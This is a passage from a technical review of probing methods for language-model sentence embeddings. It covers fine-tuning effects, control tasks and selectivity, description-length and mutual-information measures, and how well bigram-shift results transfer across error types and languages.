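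Before fine-tuning, mean pooling generally gave better scores than first-token pooling, especially for RoBERTa on coordination inversion. RoBERTa did much worse on that task than the other two models with first-token pooling but better than both with mean pooling, so testing only the first token would have understated what it encoded about clause order. The researchers attributed the difference to RoBERTa's training, which gave the first token no task that required information about the whole sentence.

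They then fine-tuned the models on four tasks. CoLA, the acceptability dataset, has 8,600 training sentences, and SST-2 has 67,000 examples from film reviews to classify as positive or negative. RTE has 2,500 entailment problems, and SQuAD has 87,000 questions whose answers the model must locate in a paragraph. The researchers expected CoLA to help with bigram shift, because it requires judging grammar, and RTE to help with coordination inversion, because it requires relating two statements.

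The effects were mostly in the upper half of the network. The table gives the average change in RoBERTa's scores over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning task | Pooling | Bigram shift | Semantic odd man out | Coordination inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | First token | +5.35 | +1.05 | +1.84 |
| | Mean | +1.74 | −0.55 | +0.02 |
| SST-2 | First token | −7.22 | −2.40 | −0.63 |
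| | Mean | −4.87 | −3.61 | −3.83 |
| RTE | First token | +0.44 | +1.22 | +3.27 |
| | Mean | −1.32 | −1.96 | −0.48 |
| SQuAD | First token | −4.33 | −3.01 | +0.50 |
| | Mean | −3.09 | −3.58 | +0.05 |

With first-token pooling, both expectations seem to hold. Bigram shift gains 5.35 points after fine-tuning on CoLA, and coordination inversion gains 3.27 after fine-tuning on RTE. BERT and ALBERT also gain 4.73 and 3.39 points on bigram shift after CoLA. But under mean pooling, most of these gains shrink to less than 2 points or disappear. The fine-tuned first-token vectors do significantly better than the mean of the original model's vectors in very few cases, so changing the pooling rule without fine-tuning would have given much the same improvement.

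The losses hold up better across pooling methods. Fine-tuning on SST-2 lowers RoBERTa's bigram shift accuracy by 7.22 points with first-token pooling and 4.87 with mean pooling. On the other two tasks, the loss is larger with mean pooling. Classifying reviews probably requires little information about word order, so fine-tuning may make that information less easily accessible, but a drop in accuracy alone does not show that it is gone.

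### Gathering information or gaining it

If the gains on the first token came from information that other tokens already held, fine-tuning should have changed how the first token attends to them. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA twice, once with a classifier on the first token and once with it on the mean. They then measured the first token's attention in the bigram-shift sentences.

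At each layer, the first token assigns weights a₁, a₂, … to all the tokens, and the weights add up to 1. Their entropy is

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + …)

and it is highest when all the weights are equal. With four tokens and natural logarithms, four weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while one weight of 0.97 and three of 0.01 give 0.17. After fine-tuning with the first-token classifier, the entropy rose sharply in the last three layers, so the first token was drawing on more of the sentence. With the mean classifier it changed little, and in the last layer it even fell.

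Entropy does not show which tokens receive the attention weight. If all the weight moved from one word to another, the entropy would stay at zero. The researchers also calculated the earth mover's distance, which measures how much weight has to move, and how far, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The largest changes were again in the first token's attention at layers 11 and 12 after fine-tuning with the first-token classifier.

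This supports the view that the first token became a better summary of information the model already had. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers did not hold the attention weights fixed to see whether the gain disappeared. But together with the mean-pooling results, it explains most of the improvement without assuming that the model learned anything new about word order.

In a second analysis, the researchers investigated the losses by putting the original word-prediction layer back on top of encoders fine-tuned on CoLA or SST-2 and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts hidden words, and a value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely words. It rose after fine-tuning on either task, and more after SST-2, which had also lowered the probing scores more. Replacing the last layers with the original ones showed that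 most of the increase came from those layers.

Word prediction can also get worse without the encoder losing knowledge. The word-prediction layer was trained on the original encoder's vectors, so it would make mistakes even if fine-tuning only rearranged them. Likewise, a linear probe can fail even if the vectors still determine the label. The researchers acknowledged that they could not distinguish lost knowledge from rearranged vectors. A multi-layer probe on the fine-tuned vectors would have been a useful but incomplete check.

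### How long the model was fine-tuned

Differences between fine-tuning tasks may also reflect the amount of training as well as the kind of task. In the 2020 experiments, the model was trained for three passes through CoLA's 8,600 sentences and one pass through SST-2's 67,000. With 32 examples per update, that is about 800 weight updates for CoLA and 2,100 for SST-2.

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, found that BERT's probing accuracy fell much further when it was fine-tuned on more data. They fine-tuned it for five passes on QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs in which the model must recognise questions with the same meaning. At layer 12, accuracy fell from 83.2 per cent to 54.1 on bigram shift and from 62.4 to 52.0 on semantic odd man out, both close to chance. With only 7,000 of the question pairs, it fell by 5.7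 and 0.7 points.

The number of updates mattered more than the variety of examples. After one pass through all of QQP, accuracy on bigram shift was 73.3 per cent. A model that saw only 7,000 pairs, but repeated them until it had made the same number of updates, scored almost exactly as low.

Mehrafarin and colleagues argued that models encode almost the same linguistic knowledge after fine-tuning on equally large datasets, whatever the task. Their results for CoLA do not support this. With about 7,000 examples from each dataset, fine-tuning on CoLA raised the bigram shift score at layer 12 by 6.1 points, while SST-2 lowered it by 4.9 and MNLI, a large entailment dataset, lowered it by 8.8. The amount of training explains much of how far a score moves, but the task still affects whether it rises or falls.

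Word-level probes show much less change after fine-tuning. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and SQuAD, among other tasks, and probed for parts of speech, phrase types, semantic roles and similar properties. After MNLI, the part-of-speech score fell by 0.2 points and the phrase-type score by 2.2, whereas a BERT with random weights scored about 13 points lower on both. They concluded that fine-tuning had not caused catastrophic forgetting, and that linguistic information can remain available even if the fine-tuned model does not use it for its answers.

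Mehrafarin and colleagues found that full training on MNLI lowered the bigram shift score at layer 12 by 19.5 points. The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different properties and, more importantly, Merchant and colleagues probed the vectors of the words concerned. In an entailment classifier, the final first-token vector must contain the answer to the entailment problem, but it need not show whether two words were swapped. The individual word vectors may still show this. Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changes a model's vectors less for text unlike the fine-tuning data. The probing sentences come from novels, so their scores may understate how much fine-tuning changes the vectors for the film reviews or question pairs used in training.

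## How much of a score is due to the probe: control tasks, description length and information, from 2019

A probe is a learning system, and the SentEval tasks give it 100,000 labelled sentences to learn from. Suppose an encoder only assigned a number to each word in its vocabulary and represented a sentence by listing its words' numbers in order. This vector would preserve the whole sentence but involve no linguistic analysis. With enough units and examples, a probe could still learn which word orders are unusual and detect swapped words. A high score would then reflect what the probe had learned about English.

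For Conneau and colleagues' translation encoder, adding a hidden layer to the probe helped most on tree depth, semantic odd man out and coordination inversion. Such a gain could mean that the embedding encodes the property non-linearly, or that the stronger probe learned more of the task itself.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe learns a task that the encoder cannot have learned. Their real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the word's vector from the first contextual layer of ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be tagged as a preposition, for example. The tags follow no rule of English, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and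 memorise its tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for three probes.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear probe, the largest probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the arbitrary ones, so its extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, it did slightly better on the control version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3). Dropout, which Conneau and colleagues had used to constrain their probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the largest probe's selectivity on part of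 speech from 4.5 to 4.1.

Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6 on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. With an untrained BiLSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was 96.3 per cent but selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the second layer rely less on recognising individual words. This is plausible, but the control task shows only that the words are harder to memorise from that layer. A probe trained on the real tags may still have used the identity of the words.

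The control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe, because a probe cannot memorise a word's tag if the vector does not identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that uses a prompt to make the language model produce the tag. This probe reached 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another experiment in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion, so the paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

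### Sentences do not recur

Control tasks work because words recur. A probe that memorises a random label for "dog", such as preposition, can use it again in the test. Sentences in SentEval seldom recur, so memorising random labels for whole sentences would not help in the test. Every probe would score about 50 per cent on the control task, and selectivity would be accuracy minus 50. BERT's 87.0 per cent on bigram shift would give a selectivity of about 37, whatever the size of the probe.

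*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on labels shuffled between sequences. On a parity task (whether a count is odd or even), these probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while probes trained on the real labels scored almost 100. Shuffling can expose an error that lets test labels leak into training, but it does not measure how much a probe can memorise.

One substitute is to attach the random labels to something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the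 same position. The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a successful state above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so position alone did not explain their performance.

A similar control for coordination inversion could give every sentence that begins with "She" one random label and every sentence that begins with "They" another. The score would measure how easily the probe can memorise opening words from the embedding. The control would not test for other shortcuts, such as the position of a name.

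For those, a better comparison is a classifier that sees only superficial features. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect test questions in a model's training data, requires two controls: a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of items. The second control suits the altered-sentence tasks, since altering sentences may create such differences. On bigram shift, Conneau and colleagues' word-pair classifier scores 63.8 per cent, so BERT is 23.2 points above this baseline, compared with 37.0 above guessing.

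A surface baseline can even outperform a probe. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compared how accurately probes and two classifiers using weighted word counts identified the type of a question. In Arabic, the better word-count classifier scored 97.4 per cent and the best probe 85.7. In English, probes on mean-pooled vectors scored 97.3 per cent and the better word-count classifier 83.6.

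### Description length

Zhang and Bowman had shown that trained encoders differ more clearly from untrained ones when the probe is trained on less data. But how much data to use is a matter of judgement. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced this choice with a measure that covers a range of training sizes.

They describe probing as a problem of communication. Alice has the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Both agree beforehand on a type of probe, its initial weights and how to train it, so they can train identical probes on the labels already sent. Alice then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. The total length of this online code is

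L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁, θᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

Here S is the number of blocks, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob have no trained probe at first, so each label in the first block takes log₂ K bits, or 1 bit in a two-way task. The probe's weights after training on the first i blocks are θᵢ. The vectors and labels in the next block are xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁, and p is the probability that the probe assigns to those labels. A correct label takes 0.07 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.95, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1, so confident mistakes add many bits.

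The following invented example has eight bigram-shift sentences in three blocks. The probabilities are those that the probe assigns to each correct label.

| Sentences | Encoder A: probability | Bits | Encoder B: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No probe yet | 2.00 | No probe yet | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Total | | 2.94 | | 5.29 |

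Without the vectors, encoding the eight labels would take 8 bits. After training on all eight sentences, the two probes might reach the same test accuracy, but encoder A has the shorter code because its probe learned the task from fewer sentences. Voita and Titov ended their blocks after 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 per cent of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time. For a SentEval task, the first block would have 100 sentences. The method needs no recurring items, so it applies directly to sentence embeddings.

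Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights along with the labels. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits, and training removes units the probe does not need. They trained the probe on ELMo's first contextual layer, starting with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For real part-of-speech tags, 55 and 35 units remained in the two layers, compared with 272 and 260 for Hewitt and Liang's control task.

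Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe scored 93.7 per cent on the real tags and 96.3 on the control tags, but the online code was much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

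### Trained and random encoders

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. The table gives results for the word vectors and for the first contextual layer of each version, on tasks that classify words, phrases or pairs of them.

| Task | Accuracy: words / random / trained (%) | Online code: words / random / trained (kilobits) |
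|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Phrase type | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 381 / 365 / 212 |

On part of speech, the trained version is only 2.1 points more accurate, but the random version needs 53 per cent more bits. Voita and Titov concluded that description length shows differences that accuracy does not. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of scale, though, since the random version also makes almost twice as many errors (4.3 per cent against 2.2). Relative to the word vectors, the random version achieves 68 per cent of the trained version's gain in accuracy and 62 per cent of its saving in bits, so the two measures largely agree. They differ more on semantic roles, where the figures are 31 and 9 per cent.

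Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, offered another explanation for the high accuracy of random encoders. Edge probing uses the vectors of one or two words or phrases, as in the tasks above. They examined 17 edge probing datasets and found that many test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same label. In the part-of-speech dataset that Voita and Titov had used for this comparison, a rule that looked up the training label could handle 98 per cent of the test items.

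Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items from the test and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. With a multi-layer probe, BERT scored 83.0 per cent on the remaining items and the random copy scored 28.0. The relative losses they report imply scores of about 97 and 80 per cent before the filtering, so the gap grew from 17 points to 55. They concluded that the similar accuracies come largely from biased datasets and that an ordinary probe is enough once the bias is removed.

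Repetition clearly helped their random encoder, but it probably does not explain all of the earlier result. Their random copy of BERT had random word vectors, whereas Voita and Titov's random ELMo kept its trained ones. The effect of this can be seen in a dataset about relations between pairs of nouns, where looking up training labels handles only 3 per cent of the test items. After filtering, BERT scored 65.0 per cent and its random copy 26.0, a gap of 39 points. On the same task, Voita and Titov found a gap of only 6 points, with 75.2 per cent for the trained ELMo and 69.1 for the random one. Trained word vectors explain that small gap better than memorised test items do.

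Ray Choudhury and Kalra also questioned description length itself. A simple probe with p weights, trained on n examples, has a description length of approximately (p/2) log n. This does not depend on the vectors, so it should be the same for a trained and a random encoder. But the approximation applies only to large n, and the online code does not use it. The online code measures how quickly a probe learns, which can differ between encoders even with the same p and n. Ray Choudhury and Kalra warned against reading their paper as a general criticism of the method.

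Their filter could be adapted to bigram shift by testing the probe only on sentences that the word-pair classifier gets wrong. Good accuracy on those sentences would be hard to attribute to the most obvious word pairs.

### How much information a vector contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be weak. They started from a formal definition of how much a vector reveals about a label. If Y is the label and E the embedding, their mutual information is

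I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit in a balanced two-way task. H(Y | E) is the average uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known. No probe can have an average cross-entropy loss below H(Y | E), and inaccurate probabilities raise the loss. Subtracting a probe's loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the embedding carries about the label, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the embedding encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, since training a probe to learn the task is how the information is measured.

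The data processing inequality limits what an encoder can contribute. For any function f, the processed input f(X) contains at most as much information about Y as X does. Averaging word vectors, for example, destroys the information needed for bigram shift. But suppose an encoder gives every sentence a different output. Then some inverse function can recover the sentence S from it. Applying the inequality to the encoder and to its inverse gives

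I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Y; S)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's output contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself does. The same is true of an untrained encoder, as long as it never gives two different sentences the same output.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed this about the full sequence of word vectors, but a single sentence embedding could still lose information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the last token's vector loses none in decoder-only transformers, language models such as GPT-2 that read text from left to right. If the initial weights are random, then with probability 1 any two different texts have different last-token vectors, both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

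In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treated the squared distance between the vectors of two texts as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability 0. They ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two texts different vectors, and showed that ordinary training does not move a model into the probability-0 set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 texts and found no two texts with the same vector in any model they tested.

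This changes what a low probe score can mean. Barez and colleagues write that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. With last-token pooling in a decoder-only model, the embedding has all the information in the sentence, so only the second explanation remains. The information may still be very hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed texts exactly from the vectors at every position, but left an efficient method for using only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions and identifies computing the answer efficiently as the difficulty.

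Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that a probe can underestimate the information in a representation. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information about part of speech than fastText. Yet in six of the eleven languages the estimate for BERT was no higher, and usually lower, because the probes had too little data to use everything in BERT's vectors. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

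### Restrict the probe, or use the best one

Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They favoured selective probes because the success of such a probe is better evidence about the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They argued that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that people also have to memorise words when they learn a language.

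The two groups interpreted the same mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang found that a multi-layer probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspected that the probe was combining separate clues about plurals and names in a way that misrepresented ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the multi-layer probe made fewer mistakes overall, so a weaker probe would be more misleading.

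Much of this dispute arises because researchers are asking different questions. The best possible probe measures what someone with unlimited data and computing power could learn from the vector. If the encoder loses no information, the answer is already known, and Pimentel and colleagues accepted that we would learn about language from perfect probes, but nothing about the vectors. A restricted probe can show that the information is in an accessible form, but only relative to the chosen restriction. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

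Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, defined information relative to a learner with limited data. Under this definition, processing can add information, and a representation can make predictions worse. With very little training data, the learner overfitted to BERT's large vectors and got less information from them than from the label frequencies alone.

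Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a different limit. They restrict the family of functions V that may make the predictions. H_V(Y | E) is the lowest average cost that any function in V can achieve with the embedding, and H_V(Y) is the lowest cost without it. The usable information is

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | E)

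If V includes every possible function, this quantity equals mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the input can increase the quantity. For example, an encrypted message contains the same information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it until the message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information.

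In the earlier example, tense depends on whether two numbers in the embedding have the same sign. If each number is 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the embedding and tense is 1 bit. The usable information is also 1 bit for a suitable multi-layer probe, but it is 0 for a linear probe, which can do no better than always give each tense a probability of one half.

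This combines the two positions. The researcher chooses V as a hypothesis about how the encoder represents the property, then looks for the best probe within V. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this idea to improve comparisons with baselines. Researchers usually train one probe on the vectors and another on the baseline, then subtract the baseline's score. This can mislead if the vectors and the baseline contain different parts of the information. Suppose the vectors reveal the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", while the baseline reveals it for all the others. The vectors would score lower, although they contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

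Conditional probing compares two probes. One receives the baseline and the vectors, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the vectors. The difference in their performance estimates what the vectors add. In RoBERTa, the usual comparison suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors decays, while the part that depends on context persists much deeper into the network.

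Hewitt and colleagues also applied the method to averaged word vectors for classifying the sentiment of sentences, so it does not require word-level labels. For bigram shift, the baseline could be the frequency of the rarest word pair in each sentence. If adding the embedding improved the result, the embedding would contain information beyond that frequency, though this could still be another simple cue, such as a rare run of three words.

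By 2026, the field had largely accepted that one number could not settle these questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a probe must be to extract it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) developed a related measure for choosing training data. Epiplexity is the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. A simple estimate is the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss. This closely resembles the part of the online code that Voita and Titov attribute to the probe, which is the bits used before it has learned the task.

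Changing a model's vectors to see what it uses also faces the problem of complexity. Some of these methods first learn a map between the vectors and the steps of a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex maps gave a nearly perfect match even for models that could not perform the task. A good match can therefore be due to the map, just as a high score can be due to the probe.

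### What accuracy guarantees in bits

Mutual information does allow one firm conclusion from a probe's accuracy. Let Ŷ be the probe's answer in a balanced two-way task, and let a be the proportion of correct answers. The binary entropy of a is

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

The probe computes Ŷ from the embedding E, so the data processing inequality applies. Once we know Ŷ, the only remaining uncertainty about Y is whether the answer is right, which is at most H(a) bits. Therefore

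I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ) = 1 − H(Y | Ŷ) ≥ 1 − H(a)

For an accuracy of 87.0 per cent, H(a) is 0.56, so the embedding contains at least 0.44 bits about the label. The table shows the same calculation for BERT's best scores with first-token pooling and for the human ceilings.

| Task | BERT (%) | Bits, at least | Human ceiling (%) | Bits, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram shift | 87.0 | 0.44 | 98.0 | 0.86 |
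| Coordination inversion | 78.7 | 0.25 | 85.0 | 0.39 |
| Semantic odd man out | 65.2 | 0.07 | 81.2 | 0.30 |

On semantic odd man out, BERT's accuracy is about halfway between chance and the human ceiling, but it guarantees less than a quarter as many bits of information as accuracy at the ceiling would.

The result holds however complex the probe is, provided accuracy is measured on new sentences. A large probe can learn from 100,000 examples how to interpret an embedding, but it cannot do better than guessing on a new sentence unless that sentence's embedding contains some information about the label.

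The embedding may provide much more information than the minimum. Suppose a probe is certain and correct on half the sentences and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, which guarantees only 0.19 bits, although the embedding provides at least 0.5 bits on average. The probe's probabilities distinguish the certain answers from the guesses, so they give a better estimate than accuracy alone.

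The bits may also come from something other than grammar or meaning. The word-pair classifier's 63.8 per cent on bigram shift implies at least 0.06 bits. We cannot subtract this from BERT's 0.44 to find the grammatical part, because both figures are minimums and better word-pair statistics might account for more. The untrained BiLSTM's disputed 73.3 per cent on semantic odd man out implies at least 0.16 bits, but if padding caused that score, those bits reflect how the software grouped the sentences.

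The calculation also does not show that the encoder made the information easier to use. The list of word numbers from the beginning of this section contains at least as much information about the label as any embedding computed from the sentence alone. Showing that BERT made this information more accessible would require comparing the list with BERT's embedding, using either the same restricted probe or the length of the online code. Neither comparison would show whether BERT uses the information.

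## Whether scores hold across error types, languages and test designs, from 2019

A bigram-shift probe learns from about 50,000 sentences altered by the same program. It may learn to detect odd sentences in general, or only the traces of this one kind of edit. Testing it on new sentences from the same dataset cannot show which, because they contain the same traces. A better test is to train the probe on one kind of error and test it on another.

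### Transfer between kinds of error

Qinxuan Wu and Allyson Ettinger ran such tests in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*. They altered sentences from the entailment dataset MNLI in four ways. The table shows what each alteration does to "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike", and how accurately a probe trained on that alteration detects it.

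| Alteration | Result | InferSent (%) | SkipThought (%) | GenSen (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier after noun | "a scarf yellow" | 50.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| Verb after object | "a bike rides" | 72.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Subject and object nouns swapped | "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man" | 50.0 | 59.0 | 62.3 | 81.2 | 85.9 |
| Wrong verb number | "A man … ride a bike" | 73.2 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 87.5 | 92.3 |

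GenSen is a recurrent encoder trained on several tasks at once, including translation, parsing and SkipThought's task. The researchers used the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with mean pooling over the last layer.

They then trained probes on bigram shift, semantic odd man out, coordination inversion and CoLA, and tested them on the four new alterations. Most of these probes scored close to chance with the three recurrent encoders, but with BERT and RoBERTa they scored clearly above chance on all four alterations. The next table gives the best result from any of the three SentEval tasks, calculated from the differences Wu and Ettinger published, which do not include RoBERTa.

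| Alteration tested | InferSent (%) | SkipThought (%) | GenSen (%) | BERT (%) | BERT, trained on the same alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier after noun | 50.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Verb after object | 52.5 | 62.8 | 63.6 | 78.8 | 93.6 |
| Subject and object nouns swapped | 51.3 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 70.1 | 81.2 |
| Wrong verb number | 50.4 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 87.5 |

Of the three SentEval tasks, bigram shift most often transferred best, especially to the first two alterations. This is to be expected, since turning "yellow scarf" into "scarf yellow" swaps two neighbouring words. GenSen's 63.3 per cent therefore need not reflect a general ability to detect odd sentences. The last row is more informative, because none of the three tasks changes a verb's form. BERT's 63.9 per cent is 14 points above guessing, compared with 38 points for a probe trained on wrong verb forms.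 BERT's embeddings therefore seem to contain some signal common to different errors, but most of what the specialised probe uses is specific to verb number.

Training on all three SentEval tasks together, with the same total number of sentences, lowered BERT's transfer scores by 0.8 to 5.1 points. CoLA usually transferred about as well as the SentEval tasks, and sometimes better, although it is less than a tenth of their size. Its sentences contain many kinds of error, which may help a probe find what the errors have in common.

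Low transfer accuracy is weaker evidence against a general signal than high accuracy is for one. A probe trained on novels might score odd sentences from MNLI higher than normal ones but still put most sentences of both kinds on the same side of its boundary. Its accuracy would then be near 50 per cent, even though the signal was present.

### False alarms and word position

Wu and Ettinger also applied their probes to the 10,000 unaltered test sentences of SentEval's subject-number task. With BERT, the three probes trained on reordered words wrongly rejected 2.6 to 4.9 per cent of them. The verb-number probe rejected 32 per cent, mostly because it had seen few past-tense verbs in training.

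All three reordering probes rejected about 66 of the same sentences, or 7.3 per cent of those that at least one probe rejected. If their mistakes were independent, fewer than one shared rejection would be expected. Some of these sentences really are odd. One is a fragment, "Fireworks, animals woven of fire and women dancing with flames", and another has "cover" where it should have "covered". The overlap supports the idea of a shared signal, and this evidence does not depend on how similar the alterations are.

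Other false alarms came from much simpler cues. The verb-object probe sometimes rejected correct sentences that ended in a verb, and the modifier probe rejected one containing "a lovely misty gray". To test how much the probes rely on such cues, the researchers removed function words such as "the" and "of" and kept the content words in order. BERT and RoBERTa lost a substantial part of their accuracy on the three reordering tasks but stayed well above chance, so the rough position of nouns and verbs is enough for part of the score. Wu and Ettinger warned against treating the detection of reordered words as evidence of deeper syntax, and cited the SentEval tasks as an example.

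They left open whether the shared signal represents grammar or only low probability, because errors also make a sentence less probable.

### Which choices reorder the encoders

Comparisons between encoders also depend on the probe and its training data. Eger and colleagues measured this effect using rank correlations between the scores of their seven encoders, averaged over nine tasks. They included only one of SentEval's three altered-sentence tasks, bigram shift.

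Changing the number of training sentences had a moderate effect on how the encoders ranked. The average correlation between rankings at two training sizes was about 0.8 for each of logistic regression, a multi-layer probe and random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. With seven encoders, a correlation of 0.79 can mean that the best encoder drops to fourth place and the next three each move up one.

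The type of probe could matter more. Logistic regression and the multi-layer probe agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.78, but their correlations with random forests were only 0.60 and 0.56. Naive Bayes, which treats each number in the embedding as a separate piece of evidence, had correlations of 0.15 to 0.29 with the other three. These low correlations are less of a concern for SentEval, which offers only logistic regression and the multi-layer probe, the two that agreed best.

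Eger and colleagues also made one class five or ten times as common as the other in the training data. Bigram shift was one of the more robust tasks to this change. Its scores still correlated with those from balanced data at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, while the correlation for subject number typically disappeared.

### What a swap means in another language

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019), in *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings*, left bigram shift out of their English and Polish probing tasks because Polish word order is much freer than English word order. English relies on word order to show who does what to whom, so swapping two words usually produces an error. Polish shows much of this through word endings. They had tried several ways of swapping words in one Polish sentence, and Polish speakers accepted most of the altered versions.

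One sentence is very little evidence, but if it were typical, the highest achievable score would be much lower in Polish than in English. Suppose a share q of the altered sentences reads perfectly well. A careful reader will call these sentences intact, and since half of the dataset is altered, the reader's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − q/2. In English, q is at most about 0.04, so this ceiling is at least about 98 per cent. If q were above one half in Polish, the ceiling would be below 75 per cent, and a score of 74 per cent, which is mediocre in English, would be almost perfect.

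Eger and colleagues compared English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian and found that bigram shift was the only task on which the encoders' scores correlated positively between every pair of languages. Two of the seven encoders only pool word vectors and ignore word order, so they must score about 50 per cent in any language. These two low scores alone push the correlation up, so it need not mean that the task works equally well in all four languages.

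For most other tasks, English scores were weak predictors of scores in the other three languages. Eger and colleagues contrasted this with Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska's finding that English and Polish results mostly agreed.

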